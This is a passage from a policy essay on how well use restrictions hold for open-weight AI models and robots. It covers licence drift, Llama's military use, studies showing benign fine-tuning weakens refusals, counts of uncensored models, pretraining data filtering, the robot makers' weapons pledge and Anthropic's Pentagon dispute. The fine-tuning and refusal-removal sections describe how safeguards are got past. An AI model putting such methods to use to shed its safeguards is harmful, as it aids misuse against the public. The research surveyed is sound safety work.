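The 35.5% figure depends heavily on those rules. The researchers counted a project as a violation if it didn't carry over a machine-learning licence's original terms. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which are designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% of the same links were violations. Some projects may not have needed to include the terms, because a program often contains no weights, only an instruction to fetch the model from Hugging Face when it runs. Its author can reasonably put an MIT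 licence on the code, and anyone who runs it still gets the weights from a page that has the original terms. If the program is a website, though, its visitors will probably never see that page.

Programmers also neglect licence terms that don't restrict use. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences. These licences mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Even when a model included both, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. Nobody gains much by removing a copyright notice, so carelessness is the most likely explanation. It probably also explains much of the loss of use restrictions.

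A missing licence is therefore poor evidence of a forbidden use. Someone might build a recipe assistant on Gemma and leave out the agreement, which breaks the requirement to pass the terms on but nothing else in Google's rules. Another person might include the full agreement with a program that writes phishing letters. McDuff and colleagues observe that scanning tools can help find where people use a restricted model but are worse at detecting what they use it for. They suggest watermarking a model's output and developing methods for recognising a model's descendants. Those could help a developer trace a phishing letter to its model, but only once the developer has found the letter.

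Losing the licence terms in derivatives still matters because people can't obey a rule they have never seen. In the leakage formula, licence drift lowers b, the fraction of forbidden uses blocked, but we can't estimate the size of the drop from the drift studies because they count documents rather than uses.

### Llama and the Chinese military

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Some of them belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute. The researchers described the tool in a paper published that June but didn't say whether the army had put it into service. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

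Meta could do very little about it. It could tell the researchers that they had lost the right to use Llama, but it couldn't delete their copy, and a takedown notice would be useless against a model on their own computers. If Meta sued in an American court, it would face the doubts about contract and copyright. Even if it won, an institute of the Chinese army would be unlikely to obey an order or pay damages.

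Even a successful lawsuit might not have changed much, because Chinese developers were releasing capable open models of their own. Meta made a similar argument in its defence, saying that one outdated American model was irrelevant next to China's huge investment in AI. This may well be true, but it is an awkward argument for Meta, which had told the American government that its use policy helped it prevent harm.

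Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Lockheed Martin and Palantir were among the companies it named as partners. Meta kept its general ban on military use but exempted these agencies and contractors.

Meta's exception suggests that its ban on military use had some effect. A large defence contractor has lawyers check licences, and it probably wouldn't have built a military product on Llama without permission. The licence could therefore keep Llama from the American military, which Meta was willing to supply, but it couldn't stop the Chinese military from using the model against Meta's wishes.

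### Whether developers are giving up use limits

Some developers have stopped using licences that restrict use. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but chose the MIT licence for R1, the reasoning model that followed. Other prominent model families, including Qwen, Mistral and IBM's Granite, have mostly used ordinary open-source licences. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are uncertain about restrictions that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

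Restrictions can also hinder the developer's own later work. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first released its Dolma training dataset with use restrictions. It later replaced them with a permissive licence, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

Several teams have counted the models whose licences or policies restrict use:

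| Date | Models counted | Share with use limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 with a licence | 26.0% | McDuff and colleagues |
| April 2025 | 605,367 with a licence | 19.0% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| 2025 | nearly 650,000 with a licence | 12.1% | McDuff and colleagues |
| January 2026 | the 500 most downloaded | 21.2% | Chae and colleagues |

The January 2024 figure combines the 24.0% of models under licences from the "Responsible AI" family with those under the Llama 2 licence. The two counts from 2025 differ by about 36,000 models, presumably because the teams defined the category differently. The number of models with use restrictions rose from about 45,000 in 2024 to between 79,000 and 115,000 in 2025, but the total number of open models grew faster, so the restricted share fell in both counts.

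The 12.1% also leaves out more than a million models with no stated licence. If we include them, about 4.6% of the 1.7 million models in the 2025 study had a behavioural-use licence. The 2026 figure covers only 500 popular models, so it doesn't show that the share has recovered. Of those models, 61.4% had permissive licences.

Releases and legal advice from 2026 don't suggest that leading developers have given up on restrictions altogether. Inkling, released in July, has a long list of forbidden uses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reported that month that leading model releases still relied on licences written by their developers. In August, Cooley described open-weight licences as increasingly customised. But a customised licence doesn't necessarily restrict harmful uses. It may instead limit the number of customers, require the developer's branding or forbid people to train a competing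 model.

Developers' licence terms are therefore diverging. This weakens the restrictions that remain, because a company that dislikes Inkling's terms can download an MIT-licensed model instead.

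## Fine-tuned versions: whether a model's refusals outlast modification

Licence terms often disappear as people copy and modify a model, but anything the developer trained into the weights stays in the file. Inkling may still refuse to write malware for someone who has never seen Thinking Machines Lab's policy, but it may not refuse after somebody has fine-tuned it.

A use policy is a written rule that affects only people who know about it and choose to obey it. A trained refusal makes a model decline to write malware even though it is able to. Another model may be unable to write malware at all, whether or not it has been trained to refuse. These two cases can look much the same to a user, but further training can change a refusal much faster than it can add a missing ability.

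### Why refusals are weaker than knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from trillions of words and word fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies that support this. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some of them, using far fewer examples. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it. According to research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small part of the weights. A company that fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose can easily disturb this training accidentally.

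In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each, on up to five harmless datasets, repeating each run three times to produce 138 versions. An AI judge then decided whether each version complied with 288 harmful requests from standard safety tests. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

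The table shows four of the models. The team fine-tuned each of them 15 times, training only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Harmful requests it complied with before | Versions that rose by 10 points or more | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
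| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did more damage. It left Llama-3.1-8B complying with between 53.5% and 84.4% of the harmful requests.

How much refusals weakened also depended heavily on the training data. The team lightly fine-tuned seven of the models, making 21 versions per dataset. Refusals weakened in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and in 15 of the 21 trained on programming instructions. Medical exam questions weakened refusals in none of the versions, and school maths problems did so in only one of the seven models. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama began to explain how to plan a bank robbery, which the original model had refused to do. After the same amount of training on maths problems, it still refused. The team cut each answer off at 128 tokens, or roughly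 100 words, so these figures measure how readily the models complied rather than how much useful help they could give.

The fine-tuned models still contained information about which requests were harmful, even when their refusals had weakened. For each original model, Cao and colleagues built a probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the request, the probe sorted at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Using activity just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. This fits the argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the output-side mechanism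 that produces refusals. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

The subject of the training data poorly predicts how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) averaged refusal rates over seven safety tests for 16 combinations of model and harmless training data. The average fell in 15 of them. Medical data lowered refusals by 16 and 24 points in two Llama models, although the medical exam questions in the other experiment had hardly any effect. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate dropped from 78.1% to 13.6% after training on programming data. One of the team's repair methods then raised it to 99.1%. The damage can often be repaired, but whoever fine-tuned the model has to notice it first.

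A general safety test may not detect the refusals a model loses through fine-tuning. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited unfair lending, the rate fell from an already low 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A lender could therefore break a developer's ban on discrimination without intending to.

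Not all published derivatives drift this way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower safety violation rates than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Some of their makers may have tested for drift or repaired it, but 14 models are too few to show much about derivatives in general.

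### Shared models with their refusals removed

People can also remove an open-weight model's refusals deliberately, at low cost, and many of them upload the result.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on Hugging Face that have had their refusals removed. The AI security company searched model names and descriptions for telltale words, collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and had a language model classify the 17,727 candidates. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. The numbers are approximate because nobody checked the classifications by hand and the search covered only one website.

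People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when new software automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each seem to be the base for about 30% of the models. Llama's licence restricts use and most Qwen licences don't, so a restrictive licence doesn't appear to have deterred many people, although a fair comparison would also account for each family's popularity.

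Other counts use different definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 matching pages on Hugging Face by September 2025, but its search terms included words like "roleplay", which don't necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of known cases and traced how models descended from one another and from particular datasets. It counted 11,598 models without safeguards, and all 84 sampled for checking did lack them, but the total includes models that never had safeguards to remove. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Each of these counts is in the thousands, but they overlap heavily and shouldn't be added together.

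The labels are usually accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified models with 19.2%.

Download figures are harder to interpret. The models in Sokhansanj's count were downloaded at least 43.1 million times, excluding about a tenth of the models, which have no download data. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made those downloads, and one person who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it again on each one. The total is also only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lin and colleagues report 19 million downloads for the most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, but that model never had safeguards, and people may well have downloaded it for reasons unrelated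 to safeguards.

Even an exact count of users wouldn't show what they did with the models on their own computers. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives, but it also mentions uses in security research and law enforcement. The software people build on these models is better evidence of what they want from them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud or writing malware. The largest group, 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. These figures are evidence of what programmers intended, but they don't show how many people used the malicious applications or whether anyone was harmed.

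In the leakage formula, b is the fraction of forbidden uses that signatories block. A trained refusal raises b mainly among people who use the official version of a model and give up when it refuses. That could be a large group, because most people have no reason to look for an altered version. Among people willing to spend a few minutes searching for one, b is probably close to zero. The altered models also raise L for hosted models, because customers who are refused can switch to them.

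### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to weapons. To measure what a model had learned, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about relevant but fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

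The filter first searched each document for terms from a list of technical vocabulary. More than 90% of documents passed this check, and the strict version removed the rest. A milder version used a trained classifier in the last part of training to put back flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on the weapons-related questions but showed no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it over 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within several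 hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, so filtering should withstand the accidental drift that weakens refusals.

Filtered models can still use the missing information if a user supplies it. They answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such a text itself, though the team points out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. Adding a second defence after pretraining made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

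Ten thousand steps is also not much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time if the data is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The datasets and tests behind their experiment cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only the harmless stand-in. If they are right, a filter protects best when the removed information is hard to collect.

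The main experiment by Maiwald and colleagues fits this view. They worked with protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins instead of text and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Leaving viral proteins out of pretraining made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected other tasks, and the effect was greater in larger models. But the team had the removed data and could use it to restore the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

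Other work from 2026 has made filters more precise and harder to undo, mostly in small models and with ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which is useful because otherwise it tended to answer them with nonsense.

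In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The resulting model, which had about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model that was only filtered before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That is a large improvement, but the fine-tuning still took only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

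Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to store specialised knowledge in removable parts of a model. In models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a part had much the same effect as filtering the data. A developer could then offer the complete model to vetted researchers on its own servers and publish the weights without the sensitive part. Anthropic's division between Mythos and Fable has a similar purpose, but it relies on safeguards around a single model, which would no longer apply if the weights were released.

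### Which restrictions filtering can support

Filtering training data suits restrictions on uses that depend on specialised facts found in relatively few documents. Some bans on helping with biological or chemical weapons are of this kind. A would-be poisoner may be able to fine-tune a model but lack a good collection of texts to train it on.

It is much less suitable for restricting the misuse of ordinary abilities. A model that can write letters can write threatening ones, and a phishing email resembles a genuine message from a bank. Surveillance uses skills that an office assistant also needs, such as translating messages, summarising documents and noticing when two records describe the same person. A developer can't remove these skills without ruining the product. Image models pose a similar problem, because people can adapt them to make sexual deepfakes.

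Removing offensive text from the training data also does not reliably make a model behave better. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing particular facts.

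Malware probably falls in between. Programming is an ordinary ability, but some attack methods are specialised enough for a filter to remove. Removing them would also make the model less useful to people who defend against those attacks.

Most of the uses that developers forbid are therefore poor candidates for filtering. In Klyman's survey, far more policies named harassment or misinformation than weapons. Weapons could do far more damage, so filtering may still be worthwhile even if it helps enforce only a few of a policy's many prohibitions.

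Filtering harmful content out of pretraining data protects only the filtered model and its derivatives. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge can download an equally capable unfiltered model, if one exists, and leakage will then be high. Several large developers have said they filter their data this way, but when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the developer had removed or how it had checked the result.

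## The robot makers' pledge not to arm their machines

On 6 October 2022, six robot makers published an open letter promising not to arm their machines. A use restriction on robots might be harder to get around than one on open weights, because a manufacturer has to build and ship every robot, while anyone can download an unfiltered model.

### What the six companies promised

Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics is an American company that makes Spot, a four-legged robot. Unitree is a Chinese company that sells similar robots for much less. In the months before the pledge, people had posted videos of guns strapped to legged robots, and The Robot Report noted that some of those robots came from the signatories.

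In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies that signed promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them. Keeping this promise is entirely up to them. Read literally, it also doesn't cover a machine designed for combat from the start.

The robot makers also promise not to support others who arm these robots. Fitting a rifle mount for a customer would clearly break that promise. Selling an unarmed robot to a university that studies weapons might not break it, because the letter doesn't define support.

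The promise about customers is weaker. The companies say they will review buyers' intended uses "when possible", and Military Times (2022) was sceptical of that phrase. A company can't easily review someone who buys from a reseller, and the letter doesn't specify what a company must do if a review raises concerns. The companies promise only to "explore" technical safeguards, so a signatory can keep this promise without finding one that works.

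The letter also makes an exception, since the companies are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This probably refers to technologies such as the armed drones that armies already had in 2022. A government might argue that it also covers a rifle on a new robot dog, but the signatories' promise not to arm their own robots does not exempt military customers.

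Nobody monitors the pledge and it has no penalties. The signatories acknowledged that it wasn't enough by itself and asked for laws against misuse.

### Refused customers and technical safeguards

Besides its pledge, Boston Dynamics has terms of sale it can enforce, which forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate people or animals. According to the *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), which the company's chief executive submitted to a US Senate forum, these restrictions have been in the terms since the company began selling robots. The pledge therefore mostly announced a rule that Boston Dynamics already had.

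The best-documented refusal came to light in May 2026, when Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell Spot to a company that equips police departments, and that employees objected to a plan to attach "flash bang" grenades to the robots. Boston Dynamics' internal ethics committee had initially approved the sale, according to a former employee. Soon after several employees complained at a company-wide meeting, Boston Dynamics withdrew from the sale. A spokesperson said it risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

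The pledge cost Boston Dynamics some revenue in this case, but the company's own review had allowed the sale, and its employees' objections seem to have been decisive. The company disputed part of the employees' account. Its spokesperson said the terms of the sale barred using the robots for protest control and limited them to situations such as hostage-taking.

Other refusals are harder to document. All Global News' *MSCHF Remote Control Paintball Gun*, apparently a reworded TechCrunch report, describes Boston Dynamics turning away a buyer who wanted Spot for a haunted house. It adds that the company can decline to renew a robot's licence, which disables the machine at its next software update. The report's main subject is a group of artists who mounted a paintball gun on Spot in 2021 and let viewers shoot up a gallery by remote control. Gizmodo recalled that Boston Dynamics had condemned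 the event.

None of the six companies seems to publish a count of the customers it has refused or cut off. The number of difficult cases could be large, since more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, according to Kelly (2025). Boston Dynamics requires its American police customers to write a policy on using the robot and share it with their communities.

Technical safeguards have made little visible progress. Playter wrote in December 2023 that Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone had armed it, and had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking", presumably in part because a rifle can weigh about as much as a legitimate camera or sensor. Playter also discussed emergency stop buttons. A robot may fall on someone if a bystander switches it off on a staircase, and an armed suspect could use the button to disable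 a police robot. Playter asked the government to fund research or offer a prize. No signatory appears to have announced a working weapon detector since then.

### Armed robots from companies that never signed

Ghost Robotics, an American competitor of Boston Dynamics, showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at a US Army trade conference in 2021, a year before the letter. It didn't sign, and the letter gave it no reason to stop. If Boston Dynamics refuses a military customer who wants an armed robot, Ghost can make the sale instead.

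Boston Dynamics did have a legal way to pressure Ghost. It sued for patent infringement in November 2022, and the companies settled in January 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics resolve patent lawsuits on robotic dog technology*. The lawsuit concerned the technology rather than the weapons, and the settlement is confidential. Still, a robot maker can use patents against a competitor's machine without proving that the competitor agreed to anything, whereas it's doubtful that a model developer has a copyright in its weights.

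Some newer companies openly plan to sell armed robots. Foundation Future Industries, in San Francisco, is developing Phantom, a humanoid robot that can carry up to 44 pounds, including lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said that pretending robots don't need weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't", according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025). Campbell (2026), in *March of the Machines*, reports that Foundation has contracts with the US Department of Defense and has run trials in Ukraine. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* describes the Ukrainian trials as logistics work and reports that Pathak expects weapons tests to begin as early as 2027.

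Phantom is still far from ready for combat. According to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, the current version has no battery, isn't waterproof and can't get up after a fall. A second version is in development.

Four-legged combat robots are further along, especially in China. In March 2026 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with the "Robot Wolf", which can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. It reportedly finds and aims at targets by itself, while a human decides whether to fire. Kharon, a company that researches security and sanctions risks, traced the machine to Wuba Intelligent Technology, a subsidiary of a state-owned arms group. In October another Chinese company, Kestrel Defense, published a video of a combat robot dog climbing out of an infantry vehicle without help. The Russian newspaper Российская газета remarked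 on its resemblance to Boston Dynamics' robot in *Шаг к автономной "стае"* (2026). The resemblance shows at most that someone imitated the design, not that Boston Dynamics supplied anything.

### Unitree's robots in military hands

Unitree is the hardest case for the pledge because it signed the letter and several groups have armed its robots.

In the summer of 2022, before the letter, Russian media showed a Unitree Go1 with a rocket launcher on its back. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its products were only for civilian use and that it couldn't trace this one, and it blamed resellers. In 2023, American marines tested a Unitree robot armed with a rocket launcher. In his statement, Playter mentions seeing a video of that test "with some surprise".

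In May 2024 the Chinese army brought a robot dog with an assault rifle to a joint exercise in Cambodia. According to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, Unitree's name was clearly visible on the robot, which looked like an ordinary commercial machine with a rifle bolted on top. Unitree said it didn't sell to China's military, and the NZ Herald reported that nobody knew how the army had obtained the robot. Duke Huang, a Unitree marketing manager, said the company had learned of the video from the internet and couldn't control what buyers did. *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* also quotes him as saying that Unitree was "thinking about how to prohibit military use in the future". If the quote is accurate, Unitree apparently had no effective prohibition more than a year and a half after signing the letter.

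In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot fires a rifle while soldiers run beside it. According to Kharon, a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2 model. That July, a college in Chongqing published pictures of a military training exercise with two Unitree robots, one carrying a rifle and the other firing a rocket.

DW found that a widely shared clip of armed humanoids modelled on Unitree's G1 was AI-generated. The 2024 and 2025 videos are much better evidence, because the Chinese military or state television released them and the maker's name is visible. The most recent footage is less informative. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows robot dogs in an exercise without naming a manufacturer. The Chinese-language report *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了，机器狗扛枪实弹射击最新画面* (2026) describes a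 live-fire drill that a Chinese army brigade held with remotely controlled robot dogs in November 2026. State arms companies now make similar machines, so an armed robot dog in China may not be Unitree's.

Someone mounted weapons on Unitree's robots, but no public evidence shows that Unitree did. The company said in August 2025 that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to the blog ThreatBeat. No published record shows a direct sale to the Chinese army either. But the lack of a record is weak evidence that no sale took place, because China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what anyone may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree couldn't legally disclose details of the army's use of its robots even if it knew them.

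The army may have obtained the robots through universities. Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, it said its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

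Unitree may never have seen those documents, and universities also buy robots for ordinary research and teaching. But a basic check on a university with that reputation should have raised the question. The evidence suggests that Unitree neglected its promise to review customers, but it doesn't show whether Unitree knowingly helped anyone arm a robot. Kharon also connects Unitree with the Robot Wolf, but only because both Unitree and Wuba have worked with the same transport data company, which is very weak evidence about who helped build the weapon.

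The American government has gone beyond this evidence. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to three agencies that Chinese robot makers, citing Unitree as its example, posed a threat through "direct support" to the Chinese military. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese companies that it says support China's military, Stan reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* (2026). Listed companies have been barred from American defence contracts since 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The list has 188 companies, including the carmaker BYD, so being on it isn't a finding that Unitree sold or armed a weapon.

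In July the US communications regulator also blocked new models of foreign-made advanced robots. Unitree warned investors that its future models might not reach the American market but said it could still sell its main existing products there (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The rule depends on where a company makes a robot, so it doesn't stop an American company from arming one.

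### Bills to ban armed robots

A law could bind outsiders and buyers as well as signatories, which is why Boston Dynamics has lobbied for one. Its lawyer Kelly Peterson testified for a Massachusetts bill in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). On 20 May 2026 the state's House of Representatives voted 155–1 for a bill making it illegal to manufacture, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. Law enforcement agencies are exempt (Ron Mariano, 2026, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*), so the grenade-carrying Spots might have been legal under the bill.

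Legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to the Athol Daily News (2026). The state Senate's version was still in committee at the end of June 2026, and neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Even so, the law firm Mintz (2026) considered Massachusetts further along than any other state. In California, both chambers passed a bill unanimously, but the governor vetoed it.

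The Senate version exempts the Department of Defense and its contractors, according to the summary of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies*. It would also let companies apply for permission to test technology that prevents robots from being armed. Such a law could deter people who mount guns on robots for online videos and companies that sell armed robots to the public, but it would not affect armies, which are the buyers in most of the documented cases.

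### How the pledge has held up, and how robots differ from weights

The pledge formally remains in place. None of the six companies appears to have publicly withdrawn, and Boston Dynamics cited the pledge when it cancelled the police sale. How well users comply varies widely between signatories. Boston Dynamics has sale terms and one documented refusal, while armies and a college have put weapons on Unitree's robots with no known consequence from the company.

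There is also no sign that the pledge has made armed robots rarer. The main problem was that military buyers could arm a signatory's product, so they didn't need to find a company outside the pledge. In the leakage formula, b was therefore very low for these buyers, even though s may have been high. Unitree alone had over 60% of worldwide four-legged robot sales by 2023, according to ThreatBeat. The pledge may have discouraged some civilian buyers, but nobody has measured this.

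Arming a robot after sale is much like fine-tuning a model after downloading it, because the maker isn't there to object. But arming more robots is much more expensive than copying an altered model, which costs almost nothing, because each one requires another robot and another weapon. Unitree's Go2 costs $1,600, according to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), and Spot costs about $75,000.

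Production also takes time. Playter said robots have a "fundamental rate limit" that software doesn't, because someone must build them reliably and affordably. Foundation planned to make 40 robots in 2025 and 10,000 in 2026. Unitree, a much more established manufacturer, shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to its *Clarification Regarding Unitree's 2025 Sales Data* (2026).

Designs spread more easily than finished machines. Martina, citing a former American defence official and three researchers on the project, reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research that the US military had funded. A pledge by the original inventors can't stop a competitor from using their designs, although the competitor still needs factories, parts and engineers to turn a published design into a product.

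Those parts give other companies and governments some influence. Imported materials make up roughly 20% of Unitree's purchases, and Kharon's research suggests they include Nvidia computing modules and Intel cameras. A supplier could refuse to sell to a robot maker that doesn't check its customers, although Unitree might eventually find Chinese replacements. By contrast, someone who already has an AI model's weights needs only a suitable computer to run it.

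Robots are also easier to trace than copies of a model. Kharon identified Unitree's university customers from procurement records, whereas nobody can compile a similar list of the people running a modified model at home. But Unitree said it couldn't trace the Go1 in Russia through its own resellers. A manufacturer could do better by recording serial numbers, requiring resellers to name their buyers, and refusing further sales to any reseller whose robots are found carrying weapons.

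## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's change of suppliers

Armies got around the robot makers' pledge by mounting weapons on robots they had already acquired. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, instead asked Anthropic to drop two restrictions on its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and about seven months later the department had moved its work to other companies' models.

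### Two limits that Anthropic couldn't enforce

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

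Anthropic had no general objection to military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had written a looser usage policy for them than for ordinary customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the arrangement. The military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

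Anthropic had little means of enforcing either limit. Once it delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't read the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block requests. Although Claude's weights were never public, the restriction worked much like a licence on open weights, except that Anthropic knew who the user was. In the leakage formula, b depended on any refusals still trained into the model and on whether the Pentagon kept its word.

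At the time, one source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to check compliance, while another insisted that it could. Lin's account is more reliable here because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut.

### The argument over "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

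The Pentagon's main argument was that Anthropic should not decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth said that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The law already limits what the military may do, and voters can replace the legislators who write it, but they have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

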